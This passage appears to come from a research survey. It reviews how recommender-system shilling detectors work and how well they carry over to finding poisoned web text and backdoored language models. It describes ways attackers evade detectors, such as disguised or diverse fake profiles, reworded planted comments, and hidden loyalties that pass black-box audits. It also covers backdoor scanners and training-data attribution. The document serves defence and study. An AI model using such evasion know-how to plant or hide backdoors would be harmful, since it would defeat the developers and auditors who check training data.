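*RDMA*(*u*) = (1 / *N*(*u*)) × Σ |*r*(*u*, *i*) − *m*(*i*)| / *N*(*i*)

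Here *N*(*u*) is the number of films the user has rated, *r*(*u*, *i*) is the user's rating of film *i*, *m*(*i*) is the film's average rating, and *N*(*i*) is the number of people who have rated it. Dividing by *N*(*i*) gives more weight to disagreements about obscure films, which are often the ones worth promoting. A 5 for a film with 17 ratings and an average of 3.1 adds 1.9/17, or 0.11, to the sum. A rating one point away from the average for a film with 300 ratings adds only 0.003.

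The other feature is the average similarity between a profile and its *k* nearest neighbours:

*DegSim*(*u*) = (1 / *k*) × Σ *w*(*u*, *v*)

Fake profiles built from the same template tend to resemble one another more than real people do, which raises this average.

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, added features aimed at particular attacks. For the average attack, one feature treats each top-rated film in a profile as the possible target and checks how closely the remaining ratings follow the films' averages. An unusually close fit suggests a fake. For the segment and love/hate attacks, a feature measures the gap between the ratings of the suspected target group and all the other ratings in the profile, which can reach four points on a five-point scale. Another feature records whether many profiles have the same suspected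 target.

Williams compared the features by information gain, which is how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. Profile length ranked highest for the random, average and bandwagon attacks. But the test averaged over eight filler sizes, and in five of them each fake profile rated more than 300 films, about three times as many as the average user. An attacker can defeat this feature by keeping profiles short.

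### Classifiers trained on simulated attacks

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine features. Researchers lacked a collection of labelled real attacks, so they simulated their own. Williams split the MovieLens 100K ratings in half, added fake profiles from 19 simulated attacks to one half for training, and tested the classifier on new attacks in the other half.

With an attack size of 1%, the classifier easily detected fake profiles from random and bandwagon attacks. Profiles from average and segment attacks were harder to detect when they contained few ratings. Specificity stayed at about 97% or higher.

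A related experiment compared three kinds of classifier on a 1% average attack. A decision tree and a support vector machine found nearly every fake profile at every filler size, but they also flagged more genuine users than a nearest-neighbour classifier did. With the support vector machine in place, average attacks smaller than 10% no longer shifted the target's predicted rating.

These results are less impressive when converted to precision. A 1% attack on MovieLens 100K adds nine fake profiles to 943 genuine ones. At 97% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags about 28 genuine users, so its precision is about 24% even if it finds every fake. On a site with 100 million genuine users, it would wrongly flag three million.

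The harm from wrongly flagging genuine profiles depends on what the site does with them. When Williams had the recommender ignore flagged profiles, its mean absolute error with no attack rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, a difference that was not statistically significant. Banning three million customers would do much more harm. The average error could also hide harm to people with unusual tastes, since Williams found that genuine but eccentric profiles were hard to tell from fakes.

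Recall fell for the average, random and bandwagon attacks as the number of fake profiles grew, probably because the fakes changed the statistics that the classifier used to judge what was normal. The classifier did very poorly against the segment attack at an attack size of 0.5% but almost neutralised it at 3%. Even a very small segment attack, however, had about the same effect on its intended audience as a 5% average attack.

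Williams also trained a classifier to identify the type of attack, and it was 97.4% accurate. But only 10.5% of the training profiles were fake, so labeling every profile genuine would have been 89.5% accurate.

### Looking for groups

Group methods look for coordination among profiles. Fifty unusual profiles that all praise the same film are harder to explain innocently than a single one, which may belong to a real user with unusual tastes. Most group methods need no labelled examples.

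An early filter ran each time the system predicted a user's rating of a film. It split the user's neighbours into two clusters and compared the clusters' average ratings of the film. If the averages were far enough apart, it removed the cluster whose ratings varied less, on the assumption that fake profiles give their target similar ratings. In tests on an attack designed to lower a film's rating, the filter removed fakes effectively, but when the attack was small, many of the neighbours it removed were genuine. When there was no attack, the filter increased the prediction error by about 10%.

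Mehta and Nejdl looked for groups across the whole site using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA summarises a table with many related columns by replacing them with a few combined columns that keep most of the variation. If two columns rise and fall together, the summary loses little by dropping one. In this application each column is a user. Real people share some tastes but also have their own peculiarities, whereas fakes made from one template mostly repeat each other. The detector therefore looks for a group *C* in which this total is large:

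*S*(*C*) = Σ cov(*u*, *v*), over all pairs of users in *C*

The covariance cov(*u*, *v*) is high when two users' ratings rise and fall together. Ten fake profiles form 45 pairs and 94 form 4,371, so a bigger attack leaves a much stronger pattern. There are too many possible groups to check one by one, but PCA avoids the need to do so.

The PCA detector had high precision and recall against a 10% average attack. It also handled a mixture of random, average and bandwagon profiles. A second method from the same research, probabilistic latent semantic analysis, sorted users into taste groups and removed the tightest one. Its recall never exceeded 80%, because it chose the wrong group about one time in five.

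The researchers gave both methods the number of fakes to look for, which a real operator wouldn't know. When a detector flags exactly as many profiles as there are fakes, precision and recall are always equal. If an operator of a site like MovieLens 100K instead always flags 7% of the original user count, or 66 profiles, recall can't exceed 70% when there are 94 fakes, and the operator removes 66 honest users when there are none. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by adding random noise to the data and comparing the PCA results before and after.

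Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham (2008), in *Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, treated the fakes as an abnormal structure in a network. Their detector, UnRAP, borrows a score from research on groups of genes that behave alike:

*H*(*u*) = Σ [*r*(*u*, *i*) − *m*(*i*) − *m*(*u*) + *m*]² / Σ [*r*(*u*, *i*) − *m*(*u*)]²

In this formula, *m*(*u*) is the user's average rating and *m* is the average for the whole site. The numerator measures how poorly the film's popularity and the user's generosity explain the ratings. The program takes the ten users with the highest scores and finds the film they rate most unusually, which becomes the suspected target. It then slides a ten-user window down the ranking one user at a time, until the ratings of that film within the window no longer deviate overall. With this stopping rule, the operator does not need to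 know how many profiles are fake. Finally, the program discards anyone who has not rated the film or whose rating goes against the direction of the attack. The method did particularly well on mid-sized attacks.

Other detectors focus on the filler items. *Shilling Attack Detection* describes a method that maps profiles so that similar ones are close together, then clusters them to separate out the attackers.

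Statistical tests can detect fake profiles by their choice of filler films. Standard attacks pick these films at random, while real people mostly rate films that many others have seen. If half of all users have rated each of ten films, and these choices are independent, a genuine user has about one chance in 1,000 of having rated none of them. A fake profile that rates 3% of the catalogue at random would miss all ten about 74% of the time. In *Statistical attack detection*, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) showed that well-designed tests readily detect the standard attacks. They also showed that attackers could evade the detectors of the time, including PCA, and that a more careful statistical detector could catch those improved attacks too.

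One graph method treats profiles as points and their similarities as links, then merges points to find the most tightly connected group. On MovieLens 100K, it outperformed UnRAP and worked well on fake profiles that rated popular films.

### Bursts of ratings and shifted averages

Timing can expose an attack even when each profile looks normal. Someone who enters 100 ratings in a minute is almost certainly using software. A sudden run of identical top ratings for one film is also suspicious, even if they come from different accounts.

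Williams tested two ways of monitoring films instead of users. The first is a control chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It raises an alarm when a film's average goes above or below these limits:

*limits* = *X* ± 3 × *S* / √(*n* − 0.5)

Here *X* is the average for comparable films, *S* is the typical standard deviation of their ratings, and *n* is the number of ratings a film usually has. The table applies the formula, with *S* assumed to be 1, to a 3% attack (28 fakes) on a typical film from each of two of Williams's categories.

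| Film | Before the attack | Alarm limits | After 28 ratings of 5 | After 28 ratings of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ratings, low average (31 ratings) | 2.61 | 2.07 to 3.15 | 3.74, alarm | 1.85, alarm |
| Many ratings, high average (246 ratings) | 3.82 | 3.63 to 4.01 | 3.94, no alarm | 3.53, alarm |

The experiment showed the same pattern. At an attack size of 3%, the control chart caught every push attack on films with few ratings, but it often missed small push attacks on films people already liked. It caught most nuke attacks of this size in every category. The missed attacks are less serious because well-known, well-liked films are also harder to promote.

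Williams's precision figures are harder to apply to a real site. The test used each film once without an attack and once with one, so half of the cases were attacks. In a real catalogue, attacks would be much rarer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

The second method compares a film's average rating over three days with its rating history. Williams inserted attacks at random times over 60 days and found that the method could often identify the attack days, but with much lower precision than the control chart. One likely reason is that the method sets its limits using the number of old ratings. An average of a few new ratings varies much more than those limits allow, so ordinary fluctuations can trigger false alarms.

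Honest people can also produce bursts of bad ratings, which a timing detector can't distinguish from a nuke attack. In autumn 2008, players gave the video game *Spore* a wave of bad reviews in protest at its copy protection. The ratings probably distorted recommendations for a while, but they came from real customers with a genuine complaint.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Detection can be useful without catching every attack. An efficient attack, which has a large effect for its size, usually leaves a pattern because its profiles have to match the weaknesses of the recommendation formula. An inefficient attack can avoid that pattern, but it needs many more profiles to do the same damage, and a flood of new ratings is easy to notice. The defender tries to detect both the patterns and the floods well enough that any attack that still gets through isn't worth the attacker's effort.

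This strategy works only if disguise makes an attack much weaker. Researchers have tested several disguises:

| Change to the fake profiles | Effect on detection | Cost in attack strength |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to the filler ratings, or shift them all up or down | Much lower recall for supervised classifiers when profiles are short | Very small |
| Rate the target 4 instead of 5 | Almost none | About 70% for an average attack on the user-based method |
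| Choose filler from popular films | Avoids detectors that look for random choices | Attack remains effective |
| Make the fakes unlike one another | Avoids PCA | None against a recommender that groups users, where the attack became stronger |
| Design the profiles around a known neighbourhood filter | Avoids the filter | Some loss |

Williams tested the changes in the first two rows. For a 1% average attack with short profiles, noise and shifting reduced recall by more than 37%. For nuke attacks, recall fell by more than 30% with average profiles and more than 50% with random ones. Without a detector, the disguised push attacks moved predictions nearly as much as the undisguised versions.

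Lowering the fake profiles' rating of the target weakened the attack too much to be worthwhile. The 70% loss in the table follows from the prediction formula, which uses the difference between a profile's rating of the target and its average rating. A fake profile with an average of 3.6 pushes the target's predicted rating up by 1.4 points if it gives a 5, but by only 0.4 if it gives a 4.

The fourth row poses the biggest problem for the defender. PCA detects fake profiles because they resemble one another, but an attacker can make them differ. In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, Cheng and Hurley (2009) designed effective profiles that had low similarity to each other and could evade PCA. Against a recommender that groups similar users, a 5% attack with these profiles increased the number of predictions of 4 or higher by 40%, compared with about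 10% for an ordinary average attack. Making the profiles dissimilar also strengthened the attack because the recommender, like the detector, relied on similarity between users.

Attackers who copy real profiles can do better still, since simple checks missed nearly all such copies in the tests by Aiolli and colleagues.

A rough calculation shows when disguising fake profiles saves an attacker money. If each account costs *c*, a share *q* of the fakes escapes detection, and each has a strength *e* relative to an undisguised fake, the attacker spends *c* / (*q* × *e*) per full-strength fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ordinary fakes but only 50% of disguised ones, which are 90% as strong. At $0.12 per account, a full-strength fake costs $0.12 without a detector. With the detector, it costs $1.20 if the attacker uses ordinary fakes and about $0.27 if the attacker uses disguised ones.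 These detection rates are invented, but they illustrate how an attacker can undo most of a detector's benefit by accepting slightly weaker fakes.

Even so, a detector can rule out the simplest attacks, and the attacker has to know which detector the site uses. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang left open whether an attacker can create effective profiles that are statistically identical to genuine ones. If that is impossible, some detector could always find a difference, though it might need many profiles.

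### From simulated attacks to real fraud

Most of the experiments above added artificial fake profiles to a dataset that researchers assumed was clean. The assumption is reasonable for MovieLens, since Lam and Riedl looked for shilling there and found none. It would be risky on a commercial site, because any fake profiles already in the training data would be labeled "genuine" and the classifier would learn to accept them.

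We don't know how closely real attacks resemble the simulated ones, because companies rarely reveal the weaknesses they have found. The Amazon campaigns that He and colleagues observed looked very different from the simulations. The reviewers were real shoppers, so a recruit could have a long history of honest reviews and only one dishonest review. That one rating would barely change features that average over a whole profile.

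The control chart would probably miss these campaigns too. For a typical product, with 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, the upper limit would be roughly 4.85 if the standard deviation was about 1, but new reviews during the campaigns averaged only 4.5 at their peak. A check on the number of reviews would have had a stronger signal, but the sellers' price cuts and advertising could also have brought in honest reviews. Group methods may be more promising if the same shoppers work for several sellers, since their purchases would overlap in ways that ordinary customers' purchases don't.

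Detection seems to be very uneven in practice. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement in 2025, removal rates varied widely between platforms. The test involved social media accounts rather than fake raters, but the platforms faced real sellers who were trying to evade detection. It measured only recall, not how many honest users the platforms removed by mistake.

The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that fakes written by language models make older detectors even less reliable. A detector trained on the random and average attacks of 2004 may still recognise them perfectly, but attackers today have little reason to use them.

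## Which detection methods work on web text

Shilling detectors work on structured data. Every rating belongs to a user and an item, usually with a timestamp, and all of a user's ratings are in one row of the table. Web text lacks this structure. A comment may appear under a name, but the same person can use other names on other sites, and nearly a quarter of pages with comments don't require an account. After a developer extracts the text, a planted comment is a few dozen words in the middle of a page that other people wrote.

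Each family of shilling detector has an equivalent for text, but some depend on user identities much more than others. The table lists them by how well they carry over, from best to worst.

| Shilling detector looks at | Equivalent for web text | What it needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar profiles | Near-duplicate search, clustering by claim | Repeated wording, or a way to recognise one claim in many wordings | Duplicate search runs on whole corpora; a related method works on captioned images |
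| Account history | Provenance of a site or part of a page | A reliable record of where text came from | Some developers block known sites; comment filters are untested |
| Influence on the target item | Training-data attribution, tests of the finished model | Access to the model, and often an example of the bad behaviour | Mostly small datasets and fine-tuned models |
| Bursts of ratings | Comparison of successive crawls | Several dated copies of the same page | None |
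| Features of one profile | Quality and perplexity filters | Planted text that looks unlike ordinary text | Planted comments passed nearly as often as natural ones |

### How accurate a filter has to be

Planted documents are so rare in a web corpus that even a very accurate filter flags mostly clean text. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, about as many as Dolma 3 had after deduplication, and 250 of them are planted. Suppose also that a filter flags 90% of the planted documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 planted documents and 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 44,000 would be planted. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take one person more than 80 working years.

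This would be a serious problem for a site that bans the users it flags, but a developer can discard all 10 million documents without reading them. Clean text is plentiful, and Ai2 left about two-thirds of its deduplicated web documents out of the final mix, so losing another 0.1% would hardly matter.

Developers may be able to tolerate losing much more data, even in post-training, where data are scarcer. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 939,343 post-training examples and removed the 20% whose effect on a model most resembled that of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of a standard attack on models' safety training by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities.

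A filter that catches 90% of planted documents is worth having, although it won't stop an attacker who can plant enough extra documents. If an attacker plants 250, only 25 get through, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to install their backdoor. To get 250 past the filter, the attacker would have to plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because a small amount of poison can be enough, which is true if the aim is to make poisoning impossible.

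The argument for discarding text freely does not hold for languages with little text. For example, a rule against state media would remove 0.19% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur ones, based on figures from Li, Haider and colleagues. Filters that look for unusual text may also make more mistakes in small languages if their designers tuned them mainly on English. Graf and colleagues think these are the languages in which an attacker could most easily make planted text a large share of the total.

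On a rare topic, a bad filter can help the attacker. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 genuine documents about an obscure product and 100 planted ones. If a filter removes half of the planted documents but 60% of the genuine ones, the planted share rises from 9% to 11%. Developers who look only at the total number of discarded documents would not notice this, so they need to measure losses separately by language and topic.

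### Repeated text and repeated claims

Group methods carry over best to web text because they detect similar profiles without identifying who created them. A campaign has to repeat its message, whatever names it uses, and software can search a whole corpus for that repetition. The software computes short fingerprints of the documents and compares only those with matching fingerprints, which avoids checking some 50 billion billion pairs.

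Waight and colleagues used a search of this kind to trace Chinese state media text, including copies on sites that a blocklist would have missed. But they had the original articles to search for, and the other sites had copied the wording.

A person planting comments can avoid both conditions. Two pages with the same short comment differ in almost everything else, so a comparison of whole documents treats them as unrelated. That may be why duplicate removal made no difference in the tests by Graf and colleagues. Ai2's removal of repeated passages would be a better defence against identical comments. But an AI model can reword each comment for almost nothing, so that no long passage repeats.

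Clustering by claim would group passages that assert the same thing in different words. It is the closest equivalent to finding fake profiles with the same target in a recommender, but it is harder. In a table of ratings, the target is a column and the opinion is a number. With text, a program first has to work out that two sentences praise the same product. It then has to distinguish a campaign from a popular opinion, since thousands of honest people may prefer the same car maker for the same reasons.

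The nearest test to web text used collections of captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that relies on poisoned examples sharing patterns, which they tend to do because they must push the model in a common direction to have much effect. The filter ranks the examples in several ways and looks for patterns on which the rankings agree. Unlike the early PCA detector for fake profiles, it can be used without knowing how much poison there is.

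In tests on 19 versions of attack, this filter suppressed a variety of them and kept substantially more clean data than some competing defences. However, it also removed innocent examples from collections that contained no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. A shared pattern is therefore grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove poisoning. Web text may be even harder to filter, because a page can contain a planted sentence among many genuine ones.

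### From account history to site history

Shilling detectors can examine everything an account has rated. Many of the features they use are averages over a whole profile, but a web comment whose author is unknown is like a profile with a single rating. The most stable identity on the web is usually the domain name, which identifies the site rather than the person posting there. A comment on a respected newspaper's site therefore benefits from the newspaper's reputation, whoever wrote it. Domain names can also change hands, as Carlini and colleagues showed by buying expired ones.

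Graf and colleagues propose two filters that use the remaining information about where text came from. Comment-aware extraction would separate readers' comments from the main text of a page, then delete them or apply stricter rules to them, for example on quality or age. Provenance-aware filtering would flag pages that let people post without an account, or give those pages less weight in training.

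No published study has tested either filter, but the team's counts suggest that both would remove little data. Only 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments, and about 0.8% had forms open to people without an account. A developer could delete the comments its software recognised and keep the articles above them. This would block most poisoning through comments if the software recognised most of them. The program used for the counts looks for traces of known comment systems, so it could miss comments on sites that built their own.

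Discussion forums are a harder case because the users' posts are the main text. Deleting them would remove practical knowledge that people rarely publish elsewhere. Developers value such material; Ai2, for example, used Reddit in midtraining. A developer could keep the username with each post and look for suspicious accounts, but only within one forum at a time.

Comment filters also don't catch text that a publisher puts on its own websites. Developers can block those sites, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network, but once other sites copy the text, they have to find the copies with duplicate search. Provenance ranks second because it can remove planted text before training without anyone knowing the text's message, but it is much less precise than the account history it replaces.

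Website owners have much of the information that a model developer lacks, such as account names and the exact times of posts, so shilling detectors would need less adaptation to work on their sites. Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and flag repetitive or unusual comments. A few software systems run most comment sections, so a better default setting in one of them could protect many sites.

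### Tracing behaviour back to training data

The operator of a recommender can remove some suspicious profiles, recalculate the target item's predicted rating and see what changes. Doing the same with a large language model would mean retraining it. Training-data attribution instead estimates the effect of removing documents without retraining. Many attribution methods use gradients, giving a document a high score if training on it would change the model's parameters in a direction that makes the suspicious output more likely.

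In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested data attribution methods on a task where the right answer was known. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. For a fact taught by *N* documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top *N*.

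In one of two tasks, the TRAK method had a recall of about 90% when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. The recall of a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions cut TRAK's recall almost to zero. The drop with more documents is a problem for defenders because a poisoning campaign spreads its message over many documents, and 250 documents is five times the largest number in this test.

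Part of the problem lies in the usual training loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then:

*usual gradient* = (1 − *p*) × *log-odds gradient*

The log-odds gradient comes from a different loss, which compares the probability of the correct token with that of all the others. When the model has learned a token well, *p* is close to 1 and the usual gradient almost vanishes. At *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. The words that teach a fact can therefore get very low scores because the model has learned them. Averaging over the whole document then obscures their scores by mixing them with those of irrelevant words.

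Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested these changes on the simplest gradient method, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading extra documents. Switching the gradient alone raised recall from 1% to 35%, counting only the top ten tokens alone raised it to 30%, and the two changes together raised it to 100%. The dataset had only about 5,000 documents, so it is unknown whether this result would hold in a web corpus.

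Plain keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words, and it needed no access to the model. For a false claim about an obscure product, keyword search may also be the easiest way to find planted documents once someone knows what to look for. But a search for praise of a famous brand would return far too many genuine pages.

Attribution can also work directly on backdoors in small datasets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and looked for them by comparing the model's internal representations. This method had nearly 100% precision, while methods using ordinary gradients did poorly. But the researchers started from a prompt that already triggered the backdoor, and 5% of their data was poisoned, two million times the share in a dataset with 250 poisoned documents out of 10 billion.

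*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes an earlier method called PoiF, which groups training files by their estimated influence on a bad output, removes the groups that did not contribute to it, and repeats the process to narrow the search. PoiF too starts from a bad output that someone has already noticed.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to attribution. *Influcoder* (2026) describes it as prohibitively expensive for modern training datasets, but Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips, mainly by calculating gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers. At that speed, 10 billion documents would take about 85,000 chip-hours, or three and a half days on 1,000 chips. Web pages may be longer than these examples and so take more time, but a large developer could probably still afford the computation.

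Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Reddy and colleagues tested whether their scores could identify examples of insecure code that had made a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A randomly chosen insecure example outranked a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in one of two models and 60.4% of the time in the other. The test was hard because the secure examples closely matched the insecure ones. Even at 86.5%, an average planted document in a corpus of 10 billion would rank below about 1.35 billion clean ones.

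### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model largely avoids the problem of rare poison, because a developer has one model to check instead of 10 billion documents and has time to investigate a false alarm. Ordinary tests of ability don't help, because poisoned agents did as well on them as clean ones in Hu and colleagues' study. Researchers have therefore built tests that look specifically for backdoors.

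Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that uses three tendencies of backdoored models. These models often reproduce fragments of the text that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. They process a trigger differently from the rest of the input, and they often respond to approximate versions of it. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then checks which fragments behave like triggers. It requires no prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

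*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, though the developers could.

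Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The team then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

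Researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking by how many relevant groups appeared near the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. However, the researchers had chosen a few of the groups because they were close to the triggers. The method also depends on a clean reference model, which may be hard to find if several developers trained on the same poisoned corpus.

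The two methods may complement each other. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's method on one of their backdoors and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the planted text, but their own method could strengthen those signs.

Larger efforts have had mixed results. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on hidden behaviour in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that statistical checks of a model's parameters are fast but become much less effective on large models. Working backwards to find a trigger did better but needs far more computing. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible inputs. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses from accidental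 patterns in clean data, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

A model's hidden preference can be hard to find without knowing its subject. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician in certain harmful conversations. Five kinds of fixed questioning never revealed the preference unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

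Belief steering should be easier to provoke, because it affects ordinary questions. A tester can ask a model to compare two rivals and then swap their names, much as Graf and colleagues did. But the tester has to choose the right rivals, and any preference the model shows may reflect what most genuine reviewers think. A model trained on the same corpus without the planted text would settle this, but nobody has one. Tests that measure influence therefore rank third, because they can work well once someone has a suspicion but are weaker at raising the first suspicion.

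A developer can still limit the damage from a backdoor that every test misses. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the harmful command has to appear then, whatever the trigger was.

### Comparing successive crawls

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. This is the nearest equivalent of looking for bursts of ratings, but no one has tested it, and crawls lose most of the useful timing information. A crawl shows only that a comment appeared between two visits, so a hundred comments posted in a minute look the same as a hundred posted over a month. The filter might also flag nearly every page with an active discussion.

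Counting pages by site or by claim would give a clearer signal than examining pages one at a time. Even a simple alert for sudden growth would have flagged the Pravda network's English-language site, whose presence in Common Crawl grew about a thousandfold in a year. However, genuine news also produces sudden bursts, which can cause false alarms, and an attacker can post slowly to avoid detection.

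Comparing crawls might be more useful for finding text that disappears. If a comment is missing from a later copy of the same page, a moderator may have deleted it, and the developer could remove it from the training data too. Carlini and colleagues' Wikipedia data suggest that waiting helps, since many more bad edits are reverted within a day than within five minutes. Ordinary websites may moderate far less, and many old comments disappear for innocent reasons, so the benefit there is unknown.

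### Filters that judge one document at a time

Features computed from a single fake profile measure how unusual its ratings are. Quality classifiers do something similar for text, as do perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model predicts poorly. Both should work well on nonsense, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted or the computed text in *Winter Soldier*.

The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of pages with fluent planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with natural comments. If 1% of pages with comments had planted ones before filtering, about 0.8% of the remaining pages would have them afterwards.

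Evidence from fine-tuning data suggests that a filter that scored each comment separately might also perform poorly, even though the rest of the page would no longer hide the comment. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which about 2% of the examples were planted but fluent and relevant. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, each on the instructions, the responses and both together, as well as an AI model that judged quality. Most setups found none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of only 0.378.

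An AI model that reads for harmful content can do better when the planted text is openly harmful. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate random samples of their training conversations for signs of concern, and it identified planted examples. But those examples encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, and such text is much easier to notice than praise for a product. The model's precision also fell as the planted share dropped from 12.5% to about 3%. Even that lower share is more than a million times the share in a corpus with 250 planted documents among 10 billion.

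Another option is to rewrite every document instead of trying to identify the bad ones. In tests by Graf and colleagues, text meant to make a model repeat its instructions disappeared almost as completely as the gibberish did. For another attack, which paired a trigger with answers to harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor needs both, so rewriting would disrupt most of these backdoors too, at least when the trigger is an unnatural string.

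Some planted behaviour can survive paraphrasing even when no suspicious wording is left. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, although audits of the finished model sometimes detected it. In their main tests they poisoned the entire fine-tuning dataset, which an outsider could not do to a web corpus.

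Rewriting kept about two-thirds of the claims that favoured one company or product, but kept the question-and-answer format in only 34.3% of the documents. That may matter because, in the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, planted text without labels for the question and answer had no effect after post-training. Rewriting could therefore weaken belief steering more than the survival of the claims suggests. However, the team did not train a model on the rewritten text.

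## Limiting what any one source can do

Every detector misses some fakes. A recommender's operator can also limit how much each contributor changes the predictions, even if no one suspects that contributor. Some of these limits come with mathematical guarantees, but their assumptions are harder to meet with web text than with ratings.

### Making the model less sensitive to odd ratings

Matrix factorisation normally minimises the sum of squared errors, so a rating that is 3 points off counts nine times as much as one that is 1 point off, and a few strange ratings can pull the model a long way. An M-estimator, a tool from robust statistics, gives large errors less weight. *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (Cheng and Hurley, 2010) uses least trimmed squares, which leaves out the worst-fitting ratings altogether.

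Mehta and colleagues concluded that M-estimators did not make recommendations much more stable, although their algorithm could predict more accurately than existing ones. A likely reason is that most ratings in a fake profile aren't outliers. In an average attack, only the target's rating is unusual. If the fakes outnumber an obscure film's genuine raters, the genuine ratings become the outliers. Trimming has the same weakness.

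Mehta and Nejdl combined matrix factorisation with their PCA detector, training the model so that flagged profiles contribute nothing to it. A genuine user flagged by mistake loses influence over other people's recommendations but can still receive her own. The method does not protect against attack profiles that the detector misses.

Some other types of recommender dilute the influence of fake profiles. One groups similar users and predicts from each group's average ratings. Its mean absolute error was 0.75 or 0.76, depending on how it formed the groups, compared with 0.74 for a nearest-neighbour method. Average attacks shifted its predictions much less than they shifted the nearest-neighbour method's. Cheng and Hurley's diverse profiles later proved effective against this design.

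Another recommender learns association rules, such as "people who like these two films also like that one", and uses a rule only if enough profiles support it. In attacks smaller than 15%, it recommended the target to 0.1% of users, while a nearest-neighbour method recommended it to between 80% and 100%. However, it covered fewer films, because it never recommends a film with too little support. The segment attack still worked, probably because its fake profiles all give top ratings to the same few films, which creates the support a rule needs.

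### Fakes that vouch for one another

Trust weighting gives more influence to people whose ratings have predicted other people's ratings well. In *Is Trust Robust?*, O'Donovan and Smyth (2006) calculated a trust score for each profile and film by using the profile as the only neighbour to predict other users' known ratings of the film, and counting how many predictions were within 1.8 points. The recommender weighted neighbours by trust and similarity and dropped those with low trust. Without an attack, this reduced the average error by 22%.

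Trust weighting did more harm than good under attack. O'Donovan and Smyth added average-attack profiles promoting *Toy Story* to a MovieLens dataset. At an attack size of 15%, the film's predicted rating rose by about 0.8 points with the standard method and by about twice as much with trust weighting. The fake profiles had all given the film a 5, so each one predicted the others' ratings of it perfectly and earned a high trust score.

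When only profiles known to be genuine could affect the trust scores, the shift fell to 0.2 points, but real sites rarely have a list of such profiles. With 100 profiles chosen at random or for their diversity, the shift was about 0.6, only a little better than with no trust weighting. These smaller panels also lost part of the improvement in accuracy.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a scheme in which fakes can't vouch for one another, because only the person receiving the recommendations can confirm that a rating was useful. The operator first chooses *n*, the number of fake identities to guard against, and *c*, the total damage to tolerate. Damage means the increase in prediction error, added up over all items. For each person who receives recommendations, the limiter then works as follows:

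1. Every new rater starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*.
2. When a rater rates an item, the system calculates how this would change the prediction. It shrinks the change until the worst possible harm is no larger than the rater's allowance.
3. If the recipient later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers the allowance by the difference in error.

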